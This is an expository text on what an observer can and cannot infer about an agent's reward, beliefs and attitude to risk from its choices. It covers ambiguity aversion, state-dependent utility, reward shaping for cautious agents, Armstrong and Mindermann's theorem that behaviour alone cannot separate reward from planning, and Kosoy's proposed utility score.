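Suppose that each unit staked on red earns *x* lottery tickets if red comes up, and each unit on black earns *y* tickets if black comes up. C stakes everything on red if 0.3*x* > 0.7*y* and everything on black if 0.3*x* < 0.7*y*, so it is willing to divide its stake only when *y*/*x* is exactly 3/7. B can divide its stake so that it gets the same number of tickets either way. If it moves more of the stake to red, its worst case is that red has a probability of only 0.3, so the move is worthwhile only if 0.3*x* > 0.7*y*. Similarly, moving more to black is worthwhile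 only if 0.3*y* > 0.7*x*. B therefore hedges at every ratio *y*/*x* between 3/7 and 7/3, and an observer can infer its limits of 0.3 and 0.7 on the probability of red from the ends of that range.

In Schmidt's experiment, participants showed almost as much ambiguity about stock-exchange events and another person's move in a prisoner's dilemma as about Ellsberg's urn. Agents like B could therefore well exist outside urn experiments.

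### Utility and reward in one-off choices

Some explanations of an agent's choices cannot be told apart, however many more choices are observed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes between two rewards that happen to make the same observed policy optimal and two rewards that differ only by a change, such as rescaling, that never affects behaviour. More observations can help only in the first case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general test. If the assumed model of the agent maps two rewards to the same data, no learner that relies on that model can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. The same test applies to two combinations of a reward and an attitude to uncertainty.

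One-off choices cannot separate an agent's utility function from its reward function. An agent with reward *r* and utility *U* ranks gambles by Σ *p*ᵢ*U*(*r*(*x*ᵢ)), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ, so its choices depend only on the combined function *U*(*r*(*x*)). For example, an agent with reward *x* and utility √*x* makes the same one-off choices as a risk-neutral agent with reward √*x*, whatever the probabilities and stakes.

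Rewards that add up over time can separate them. If both agents have already earned 10, A takes the square root of its total reward and prefers the bet, as in the table. The risk-neutral agent adds the square roots of the separate rewards. It gets √10 + √4 ≈ 5.16 from the cash and √10 + ½√10 ≈ 4.74 from the bet, so it takes the cash.

The learner can conclude that A is cautious only if it rules out rewards that depend on past earnings. Let *y* be the total earned so far, and suppose a risk-neutral agent receives the reward *U*(*y* + *r*) − *U*(*y*) at each step. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to *U*(*G*) − *U*(0), so this agent behaves exactly like the one with utility *U*. For the offer with 10 already earned, it values the cash at √14 − √10 ≈ 0.58 and the bet at ½(√20 − √10) ≈ 0.65, so it bets, as A does.

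That rule is often sensible but can fail. A hungry person values a first meal more than a second out of taste rather than caution. The learner can first use choices between guaranteed outcomes, which the utility function doesn't affect, to learn how the agent values a second meal on top of a first, and then turn to gambles.

### Beliefs and the value of outcomes

A belief and a taste can also imitate each other. Suppose that the value of money to an agent depends on what happens, so that an amount *x* has value *u*ₛ(*x*) in state *s*. The agent ranks bets by

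Σ *p*(*s*)*u*ₛ(*x*ₛ),

where *x*ₛ is what the bet pays in state *s*. Now choose any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state, multiply *p*(*s*) by *a*(*s*), and divide *u*ₛ by *a*(*s*). Each product stays the same. Dividing the new weights by their sum turns them into probabilities and changes only the overall scale, so the agent's choices stay the same too. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, credits the economist Edi Karni with often making this observation.

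Agent C has a double of this kind, which knows that half the balls are red but values each unit of winnings at 0.6 when red comes up and 1.4 when black does. It values the bet on red at 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, the bet on black at 0.5 × 1.4 × 10 = 7, and the cash at 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 4 = 4. C assigns the same values, so betting on black reveals a mistaken belief only if the agent doesn't care about the colour itself. We can tell the two apart by letting them count the balls. C then bets on red, while the double, which already knew the proportions, still takes the cash.

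Few people care about the colour of a ball, but drivers care a great deal about collisions. The cautious driver who acts as if there were a 1 in 40 chance of losing 500 units may have misjudged the odds, or may know that they are 1 in 1,000 and regard a collision as a loss of 12,500 units. The expected loss is 12.5 units in both cases, so the driver keeps the gap. If a reliable warning system displays the true odds, only the driver who had misjudged them closes the gap.

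*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) shows how large the error can be. Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man paralysed, and his risk-neutral wife gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is willing to pay at most $10,000 for the policy. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases concludes that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. In fact, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. At a premium of $10,000, her possible loss and gain are equal once weighted by probability and the value of a dollar to her. In thousands of dollars, the loss if he recovers is 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 81, and the gain if he doesn't is 0.9 × 1 × 90 = 81.

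An observer can sometimes tell from an agent's choices that his utility depends on the state. In Baccelli's version of the problem, Mr. Smith thinks that his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. Suppose that he would become more cautious if she died, so that an amount *x* is worth *x* to him if she survives but only √*x* if she dies. He can bet on her death or on some event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives. For a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 exceeds 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 exceeds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His apparent ranking of the two probabilities depends on the stakes, which alerts the observer that his bets are not a reliable guide to his beliefs.

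If each unit of money were worth half as much to Mr. Smith after her death, his bets would not reveal it. The products of probability and value would be 0.5 × 1 if she survived and 0.5 × 0.5 if she died, so all his choices would also fit a two-thirds chance of survival with money worth the same in both cases. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that the standard way of defining probabilities from choices therefore relies on a tacit convention that utility doesn't depend on the state. Baccelli adds that models built for Ellsberg's choices face the same problem, so giving the agent a set of beliefs doesn't solve it.

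Every split between belief and taste predicts the same bets while the agent's probabilities stay fixed, so some theorists have replied that the split doesn't matter. But it does matter when new information changes those probabilities, or when someone wants to use the agent's belief as expert advice. In Tsakas's example, an employer who wants to know the husband's chance of recovery would be badly misled by the figure of 90%.

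Tsakas proposes recovering the belief from a different set of bets. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife bets on which he got, once on the condition that he recovers and once on the condition that he doesn't. Within each condition, money is worth the same to her whichever he got, so its value cancels out of the bet.

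Suppose, for example, her bets imply that she puts the chance he got the placebo at 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. Let *R* be the overall probability she gives to his recovery in the trial. He is known to have an even chance of getting the placebo, so 0.2*R* + 0.6(1 − *R*) = 0.5, which gives *R* = 0.25. Her probability that he recovers if given the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also her original belief about his recovery.

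The method needs an event with known odds, such as a trial, that is informative about recovery. It also assumes that once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. No ordinary bet can test this assumption, but it is much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

Another approach asks the agent to rank bets under hypothetical probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, one system of axioms by Karni and David Schmeidler yields a unique probability, which may differ from the standard one even when the agent's preferences look independent of the state. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in a similar way. If that is right, a learner can infer only the product of probability and utility from recorded behaviour alone.

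### Reward scale, fear and noise

In the penalised model, the price θ has the same units as the reward. Multiply every reward by a positive number *c* and replace θ by *c*θ. If *V* solves the original equation, *cV* solves the new one, because for each action

*c r* − γ(*c*θ) log E_*q*[e^(−*cV*(*s′*)/(*c*θ))] = *c* { *r* − γθ log E_*q*[e^(−*V*(*s′*)/θ)] }.

Multiplying the rewards and θ by the same factor multiplies the value of every action by that factor, so the agent makes the same choices. For example, an agent with θ = 12.2 is indifferent between a certain reward of 4 and a coin toss that gives 10 or nothing. An agent with θ = 122 is indifferent between the same options when the rewards are 40 and 100. A value of θ therefore doesn't measure caution until the learner fixes the unit of reward, for instance in money. The fraction λ of a CVaR agent has no units, so it doesn't need this step.

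Softmax noise works the same way. Its temperature τ divides each action's value inside the exponential, so doubling the values and τ together changes nothing. With τ = 1 and options worth 4 and 3, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. It does the same with τ = 10 and options worth 40 and 30. For a noisy agent with a penalty, scaling the rewards, θ and τ together leaves behaviour unchanged, so the learner can recover only their ratios.

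Researchers often set τ = 1, which loses no generality if θ remains free. Fixing θ as well is a substantive assumption. The learner would then infer small rewards for an agent that chooses erratically, and because an agent whose rewards are small compared with θ is nearly risk-neutral, it would mistake the agent's inconsistency for a lack of caution.

Noise can also hide how much a gamble is worth to the agent. If the gamble is worth *w* and the alternative is a sure *x*, the agent gambles with probability 1/(1 + e^((*x* − *w*)/τ)), where τ is the noise level. At *x* = 4, an agent with *w* = 3 and τ = 1 gambles 27% of the time, and so does one with *w* = 2 and τ = 2. At *x* = 3, the first agent gambles 50% of the time and the second 38%. Repeating the choice with several sure amounts separates caution from noise, because caution changes the amount at which the agent is equally likely to choose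 either option, while noise makes the gambling rate change more gradually around that amount.

A change in the benchmark probabilities can also offset a change in θ. An agent that is indifferent between a sure 4 and a bet for 10 may believe the odds are even and have θ = 12.2. It may instead be more fearful, with θ = 5 and a benchmark chance of winning of 0.64, or be risk-neutral and believe the chance is 0.4. Raising the prize to 1,000 distinguishes these three agents if each one's benchmark stays the same, because they value the larger bet at about 8.4, 5.1 and 400 respectively.

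An economist who studies a single economy usually can't vary the stakes like this. Christensen considers data on consumption and asset returns, which may reveal the worst-case distribution. For the bet on 10, a worst-case chance of 0.31 could come from a benchmark of 0.5 with θ = 12.2, or from a benchmark of 0.77 with θ = 5. He proves that for every θ some benchmark produces the same worst-case distribution, so these data can't separate θ from the benchmark, even if the learner knows the agent's reward and discount factor. The learner must take the benchmark from elsewhere, such as observed frequencies or surveys of forecasters.

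Christensen gives conditions under which asset prices determine θ and the discount factor, at least among nearby values, when the benchmark and the reward are fixed. He cites a 1999 result by Lars Peter Hansen and co-workers that, in a standard linear model, consumption and investment alone cannot separate θ from the discount factor, but the prices of risky assets can.

### Potential shaping for a cautious agent

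Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to each reward and doesn't change what a risk-neutral agent does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that this result applies when the process never ends or ends in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. The potential Φ has to be zero in that final state, or the agent could gain by choosing where to finish. The original 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

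The result extends to many cautious agents. In the step-by-step equation for a risk measure ρ, let the reward depend on the next state as well:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of ρ( *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*) ).

Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément write step-by-step CVaR in this form, with each later reward inside a risk measure. Now add the shaping term and try *V* − Φ as the new value function. The expression inside ρ becomes

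*r* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ[*V*(*s′*) − Φ(*s′*)] = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The terms in Φ(*s′*) cancel in every outcome before ρ is applied. Φ(*s*) is a constant once the agent is in state *s*, so translation invariance lets us move it outside ρ. The value of every action in *s* therefore falls by Φ(*s*), and the ranking of actions doesn't change. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same relation for risk-neutral agents, with the new value equal to the old value minus Φ(*s*).

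The proof covers step-by-step coherent measures and the worst case over a rectangular set. It also covers the penalised model, whose equation takes this form when ρ is the exponential formula with θ replaced by γθ. The same holds for agents that react to surprises, because shaping changes the outcome and the agent's expectation by equal amounts, so the surprise is unchanged.

For all these agents, the reward must be able to depend on the next state. If the learner replaces Φ(*s′*) by its average, a risk-neutral agent's choices stay the same, but a cautious agent's may change. Take γ = 1 and the CVaR agent that values the voucher bet at 3.3. Let Φ be 10 in the state where the agent has won the voucher but not yet collected it, and 0 elsewhere. Proper shaping adds 10 when the agent wins and subtracts 10 when it collects, so the bet is still worth 3.3. The averaged version adds 5 as soon as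 the agent chooses the bet, and still subtracts 10 on collection. The bet now yields 5 whichever ball comes up, so the agent prefers it to the cash. Ma and Yu (2019), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, warn about the same simplification, which distorts the distribution of rewards.

Some learners avoid the ambiguity by restricting the reward. In Cheng and colleagues' model, costs depend only on the current state. If any state can follow any other, only constant potentials fit this restriction.

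Shaping generally affects the behaviour of an agent with a fixed utility of the total return. The shaped return is *G* − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state, so the agent maximises E[*U*(*G* − Φ(*s*₀))], as though it had started with a different amount of money. If Φ(*s*₀) = −10, agent A behaves as if it had already earned 10 and takes the bet instead of the cash. Exponential utility and CVaR of the total return are exceptions, because adding a constant to the return doesn't change which choice they favour.

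A learner that infers the reward and the utility together faces the ambiguity again, because replacing *U*(*x*) by *U*(*x* + Φ(*s*₀)) undoes the shift. Observing the agent from several starting states with different potentials can help, because a single shift of *U* cannot undo the shaping for all of them, except in special cases such as exponential utility.

This matters when an engineer takes a reward inferred from a reckless driver and gives it to a more cautious car. If the driver's and the car's attitudes to uncertainty are both step-by-step and translation-invariant, an unknown shaping term in the reward does no harm as long as the car uses the driver's discount factor. If the car instead maximises a power utility of its total return, the unknown term can change how cautiously it drives.

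### Which contrasts the data need

Before fitting a model, a learner can check whether the recorded choices contain each contrast in the following list. If a contrast is missing, the distinction listed with it comes from the learner's assumptions.

| To separate | Look for | The learner must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A dislike of the prize from any attitude to uncertainty | Choices between certain outcomes | The agent knows what each action leads to |
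| A utility of total return from caution that ignores past earnings | The same gamble after different earnings | Rewards add up, and the agent counts past ones |
| Doubt about the odds from a mistaken belief | Bets on an event and on its opposite | Winnings are worth the same either way |
| Doubt about the odds from a dislike of known risk | The same gamble with unknown and with known odds | The agent trusts the stated odds |
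| A mistaken belief from a state-dependent reward | A known change in the odds, or bets on a related event | Tastes stay the same, or the agent has no stake in the related event |
| An exponential penalty from scale-free caution such as CVaR | The same gamble at much larger stakes | The attitude is the same at both scales |
| Noise from caution | Repeated choices against several sure amounts | The noise doesn't depend on the amount |
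| The benchmark model from θ | Evidence about the benchmark from outside the choices, or varied stakes | The agent uses that benchmark, or keeps the same one at all stakes |
| The scale of the reward from θ and τ | No behaviour can show this | A unit, such as money |

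## Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from planning

A few well-chosen offers were enough to tell agents A, B, C and D apart only because each agent wanted more of its reward rather than less and picked the option that looked best given its beliefs and its attitude to risk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that can't assume this. They prove that if the planner could be anything, the learner can infer nothing about the reward from behaviour. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy in such cases, doesn't solve the problem.

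### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start with an MDP that has no reward. A candidate reward *R* gives each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1, and a policy picks one action in each state. The planner *P* can be any function from rewards to policies. A planner-reward pair (*P*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy π if *P*(*R*) = π.

In this setting, the learner knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so it can learn nothing more by observing the agent. The state can include the whole history, so the setting also covers agents like A, whose choices depend on past earnings.

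The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward *R*, some planner *P* satisfies *P*(*R*) = π. The proof takes *P* to be the planner that outputs π for every reward. Behaviour restricts the planner hardly more than it restricts the reward, since any planner that outputs π for at least one reward is compatible with π. The driver who keeps a long gap may therefore have a reward that values collisions above all else and a planner that is very bad at causing them.

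Extra environments resolved some of the ambiguities in the previous section, but they can't resolve this one, because an unrestricted planner can match the behaviour in each new environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also put it in terms of probability. To update its beliefs about the reward, a learner needs the probability of the observed policy under each reward,

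Pr(π | *R*) = Σ Pr(π | *R*, *P*) Pr(*P*),

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior probability Pr(*P*) for each planner, this quantity is undefined.

The driver example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on that prior. Suppose the learner thinks the time saved is equally likely to be worth 10 units or 0.4 units. It also thinks the driver is a cautious planner with probability *c* and a risk-neutral one with probability 1 − *c*. Both planners keep the gap if the time is worth 0.4, but only the cautious one does if it is worth 10. After seeing the gap, the learner should therefore give the value of 10 a probability of *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 47% if *c* is 0.9 and 9% if *c* is 0.1. Seeing the driver keep the same gap a thousand more times would not change either figure.

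### How badly a helper can do

Suppose that a helper, such as a self-driving car, has to act on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward. Let *V*_*R*(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward *R*. The regret of π is the return it gives up compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, *R*) = max *V*_*R* − *V*_*R*(π).

Tom Everitt and co-workers proved a bound on regret in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here, because a biased person's policy is like a corrupted version of the best one. For any policy π that the helper might follow,

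max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *R* and π′ of Reg(π′, *R*).

In words, whatever the helper does, under some reward it does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

The bound follows from comparing each reward with its negative. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every return, so the best policy for −*R* is the worst policy for *R*. Therefore

Reg(π, *R*) + Reg(π, −*R*) = [max *V*_*R* − *V*_*R*(π)] + [*V*_*R*(π) − min *V*_*R*] = max *V*_*R* − min *V*_*R*.

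The right-hand side is the largest regret that any policy can have under *R*, and at least one of the two terms on the left must be half of it or more. Choosing the *R* with the widest range gives the bound.

For example, suppose a helper makes a single choice between two actions, each worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always picks the same action, its regret could be as high as 2, the maximum possible. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret. This argument requires both *R* and −*R* to be possible, so a helper with good grounds for ruling out −*R* can do much better.

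### Simple explanations that are wrong

No-free-lunch theorems are common in machine learning but rarely cause concern. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and give different predictions for the next one, but learners can still predict well by favouring simple curves. The same approach would work for inferring rewards if the simplest planner-reward pair were the right one.

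Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program for them is much shorter than the list itself.

Of the four kinds of wrong pair that matter here, three are degenerate, meaning that the learner can construct them mechanically from the policy. The fourth is (−*P*, −*R*), which negates both the planner and the reward of the true pair (*P*, *R*). Given any reward, the planner −*P* behaves as *P* would if given the negative of that reward.

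| Pair | Planner | Reward | The driver, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing, and keeps the gap out of habit |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Wants only to do whatever it does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything it does, and always does what it hates most |
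| Negated | −*P* | −*R* | Wants delays and collisions, and plans carefully to avoid them |

All four pairs reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly. For the negated pair, (−*P*)(−*R*) = *P*(*R*) = π. But a helper would act very differently depending on which pair it believed. It would have no reason to prefer any action under the indifferent pair's reward, and would copy the driver, including the driver's mistakes, under the greedy pair's. It would do anything except what the driver would do under the anti-greedy pair's reward, and would seek out collisions under the negated pair's.

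The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, because adding a few instructions to that pair's shortest program produces each of them. The first added instruction applies the pair's planner to its reward, which gives π. For the indifferent pair, further instructions wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, they define a reward of 1 for following π and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair uses the greedy pair's instructions with two minus signs added.

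How long these additions are depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but the constant can be as large as one likes. A contrived language could even write the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c*-reasonable if these conversions, including the reversal of both signs, never add more than *c* to the length of a pair. They prove two results for any such language:

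- Each degenerate pair is at most *c* longer than the simplest compatible pair.
- The lengths of a pair and its negation differ by at most *c*, since reversing the signs twice gives back the original.

Ordinary programming languages plausibly have a small *c*, because a programmer can write each conversion in a few lines. But this is a judgement rather than a theorem, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

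Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair incurs no extra penalty, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower, since it must run π once for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it can avoid these repeated runs if it may read the program that computes the reward, since it can then recognise π in that program and run it only once.

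Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

### Is the true pair more complex?

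These two results don't show that a preference for simplicity picks a wrong pair. A standard simplicity prior gives each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*). If the true pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 500 bits longer, the prior would favour the true pair by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. The case against Occam's razor therefore also requires the true pair to be much more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they call this a conjecture because they can't formalise what makes a pair reasonable. They add that anyone who could would probably have solved the whole problem.

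Their main argument is that human biases take a long time to describe fully. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and co-workers in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the agent never makes a mistake in the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is equally mistaken in the anti-greedy pair.

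Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries in 1974, some thought one answer rational and some the other, and a few changed their minds after hearing an argument. A planner-reward pair has to represent preferring the sure million as either an error or a taste, and the choice alone doesn't show which it is. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences, and they haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative, but not a proof.

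These arguments do not quite establish the conclusion. It depends on whether the true pair is complex compared with the simplest way of producing the policy, and human behaviour is itself very complex. If the brain holds something like a reward and feeds it to something like a planner, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might do the same. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they need extra instructions. The two proved results are consistent with this possibility.

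One can reply that the true pair of planner and reward produces both the policy and a record of where each action falls short of what the agent wants. A program that produces both is longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless the latter happens to contain the true pair. If a thousand programs of roughly the minimum length produce the same policy, we would need a special reason to expect the true pair to be the shortest.

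A robot's code may well contain a table of rewards and a planning routine, which would be a reason to describe its behaviour in those terms. The case is weaker for people, because nobody has found a reward function in the brain, and the shortest description of human behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward.

Even for the robot, simplicity does not reliably identify the sign of the reward. A program that maximises a reward is as short as one that minimises a cost. If the robot's designers wrote down the distance to its destination and programmed it to minimise that number, the simplest pair might be a planner that minimises and a "reward" for being far away. Reversing both signs changes the length of the description by a few symbols at most, and the shorter description may have the wrong sign.

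Another objection is that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and these also have degenerate versions, such as a law that lists everything that happens, but physicists still trust simplicity. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a rival to general relativity that makes the same predictions. No data will change the relative probability of the two theories, but this is harmless because we could use either one to make predictions.

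*R* and −*R* predict the same behaviour, but a helper that acts on one will do the opposite of a helper that acts on the other. Physicists can use their laws to work out what would happen in cases they haven't observed, which they couldn't do with only a list of events. A learner can do this with the policy, which already specifies what the agent would do in every situation. Dividing the policy into a planner and a reward adds a judgement about which of those actions are mistakes.

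### The cautious agent's double

Negation takes a striking form when the agent is robust. Let *E*ₚ[*G*_*R*] be the expected return of a policy under reward *R* if *p* is the true model of the world. A robust agent picks the policy with the highest value of min *E*ₚ[*G*_*R*], where *p* runs over its uncertainty set. Reversing the reward reverses every expected return, so

min over *p* of *E*ₚ[*G*_*R*] = −max over *p* of *E*ₚ[*G*_(−*R*)].

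The policy that maximises the left-hand side also minimises max *E*ₚ[*G*_(−*R*)]. A cautious agent with reward *R* therefore behaves exactly like an agent with reward −*R* that scores each policy by its best case and chooses the one with the lowest score.

Agent B has a double of this kind. B thinks that between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls are red, and values the voucher at 10 units and the cash at 4. The double values them at −10 and −4, and chooses the option with the lower score. It scores the bet on red by its best case, which is 30 winning balls because the double dislikes the voucher. The bet therefore scores −3 and the cash −4, so the double takes the cash, as B does. Once both have counted 50 red balls, B values the bet at 5 and takes it. The double scores the bet at −5, below the −4 for the cash, and takes it too.

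Choices between guaranteed outcomes don't distinguish the double from B either. If both are offered 8 units of cash or the voucher, B takes the voucher because 10 is more than 8, and the double takes it because −10 is less than −8. Every number in the double's calculation is the negative of one in B's, so they make the same choice whatever the offer.

The other cautious agents have doubles too. A CVaR agent maximises the average of its worst outcomes, and its double minimises the average of its best ones. The double of an agent with penalty coefficient θ minimises θ log E[e^(*v*/θ)], where *v* is the value of an outcome under −*R*. A risk-seeking agent with exponential utility would use the same expression to value its prospects, but the double chooses the prospect it values least.

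If −*R* is a cost, max *E*ₚ[*G*_(−*R*)] is the worst-case cost, which engineers design cautious controllers to minimise. The controller and the double follow the same equations, so they behave identically. They differ only in whether −*R* measures something the agent wants to avoid or something it wants.

Looking inside the agent may help separate its reward from its planning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, which he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. These two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

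If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is above one half or below it. This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning does represent that chance. In a human brain, we would first have to find out what the corresponding signals represent.

### What restricting the planner buys

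A learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting which planners it considers. For example, it might assume that the agent maximises the CVaR of its reward for some fraction λ. This rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and negated pairs, because every planner in this family prefers more reward to less when nothing is uncertain. A single choice between two sure amounts then reveals the sign of the reward. If the learner also knows the rewards, as in the earlier coin example, two choices are enough to confine λ to a narrow range.

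If the learner doesn't know the rewards, it can't rule out a degenerate reward that gives the agent 1 for every action that follows π. The agent can collect this reward with certainty at every step, so no attitude to risk gives it a reason to do anything else. The reward therefore fits the behaviour for every λ, and the learner finds out nothing about the agent's caution. The learner has to restrict the reward as well, for instance by assuming that it depends only on what the agent ends up with and that a prize is worth the same in every offer.

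Behaviour can contradict such assumptions. If an agent takes a sure 4 instead of the coin toss for 10, but then takes the coin toss instead of a sure 4.5, no λ fits both choices. But if some λ does fit, planners outside the family fit just as well, so the fit doesn't show that the family is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they encode a view of which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner has to decide whether caution is a flaw in the agent's planning or part of what the agent wants. For example, a self-driving car might learn that the driver values the time saved by following closely at 10 units and acts as though a collision had a 1 in 40 chance. If the driver has misjudged the odds, the car should use the true odds and close the gap. If the driver knows the odds and doesn't want to run the risk, the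 car should keep its distance. Separating reward from attitude doesn't determine which of the two to carry over to the car.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches much the same conclusion without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the person's behaviour, including the errors. A helper can do better than the person only if its model marks some of the person's actions as mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

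Christiano thinks the approach works in narrow domains, where people are close to rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. By that standard, a family of risk attitudes is a reasonable assumption for small monetary bets. It is much less safe for choosing a career, where it is far from obvious what a perfectly rational version of the person would do.

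Most methods make their normative assumption by fixing the planner, for example as softmax choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes another example, a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and co-workers that estimates the probability that an observed system is an agent with goals rather than "just a device". It gives simple utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent takes the best action apart from an occasional random one. Methods that learn the planner from data also need a starting assumption, such as what the reward is in a few tasks.

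People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the learner's problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that the answers are honest and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

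### Scoring a reward by how hard it is to satisfy

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) takes the opposite side from Armstrong and Mindermann and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function after all. The idea is to credit the agent with a utility function if the agent is very good at satisfying it and the function is simple. One way to write such a score is

score(*U*) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π by *U*) − *K*(*U*).

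The first term is large if hardly any policy matches the agent's performance, and the second penalises complicated utility functions. It matters how the random policies are drawn. In this version they come from a simplicity prior, which gives a policy π a probability of about 2^(−*K*(π)).

Suppose that a chess program takes 50,000 bits to describe, and that "win at chess" takes 1,000. If a random policy plays as well as the program with probability 2^(−40,000), this utility function scores 39,000. The wrong explanations score far less:

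- Every policy does equally well by a utility of zero, so the first term is 0 and the score is slightly negative.
- A utility that rewards only what the program does needs about 50,000 bits, because it contains the program. A random policy matches it with probability 2^(−50,000), so the two terms roughly cancel. Kosoy likewise expects a contrived function of this kind to fail the test.
- Almost every policy does at least as well as the program by "lose at chess", so the first term is close to 0 and the score is about −1,000.

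The score thus determines the sign of the reward, which simplicity alone couldn't do. This works because the score is based on the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though weaker and more natural than assuming a specific planner. The score would give the wrong sign for an agent that really was working against itself.

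A commenter on Kosoy's article points out a difficulty with the first term. A program that searches every possible game of chess has a short description and, given enough time, would play perfectly. If that description takes only 1,500 bits, a random policy plays perfectly with a probability of about 2^(−1,500), and the score for "win at chess" falls from 39,000 to about 500. Kosoy accepts the point, regards the version without computing limits as a toy model, and expects a realistic version to penalise computation as well as length.

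Kosoy also conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially the same. The conjecture is false as stated, because setting the agent's utility function to zero after some action the agent never takes leaves its policy optimal. Kosoy thinks a modified version may hold.

Even a corrected version might not help a real agent. Kosoy expects the utility function to be fully recoverable only in the limit of a perfect agent, whose choices a helper can't improve. For any real agent, errors in the inferred utility function could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully.

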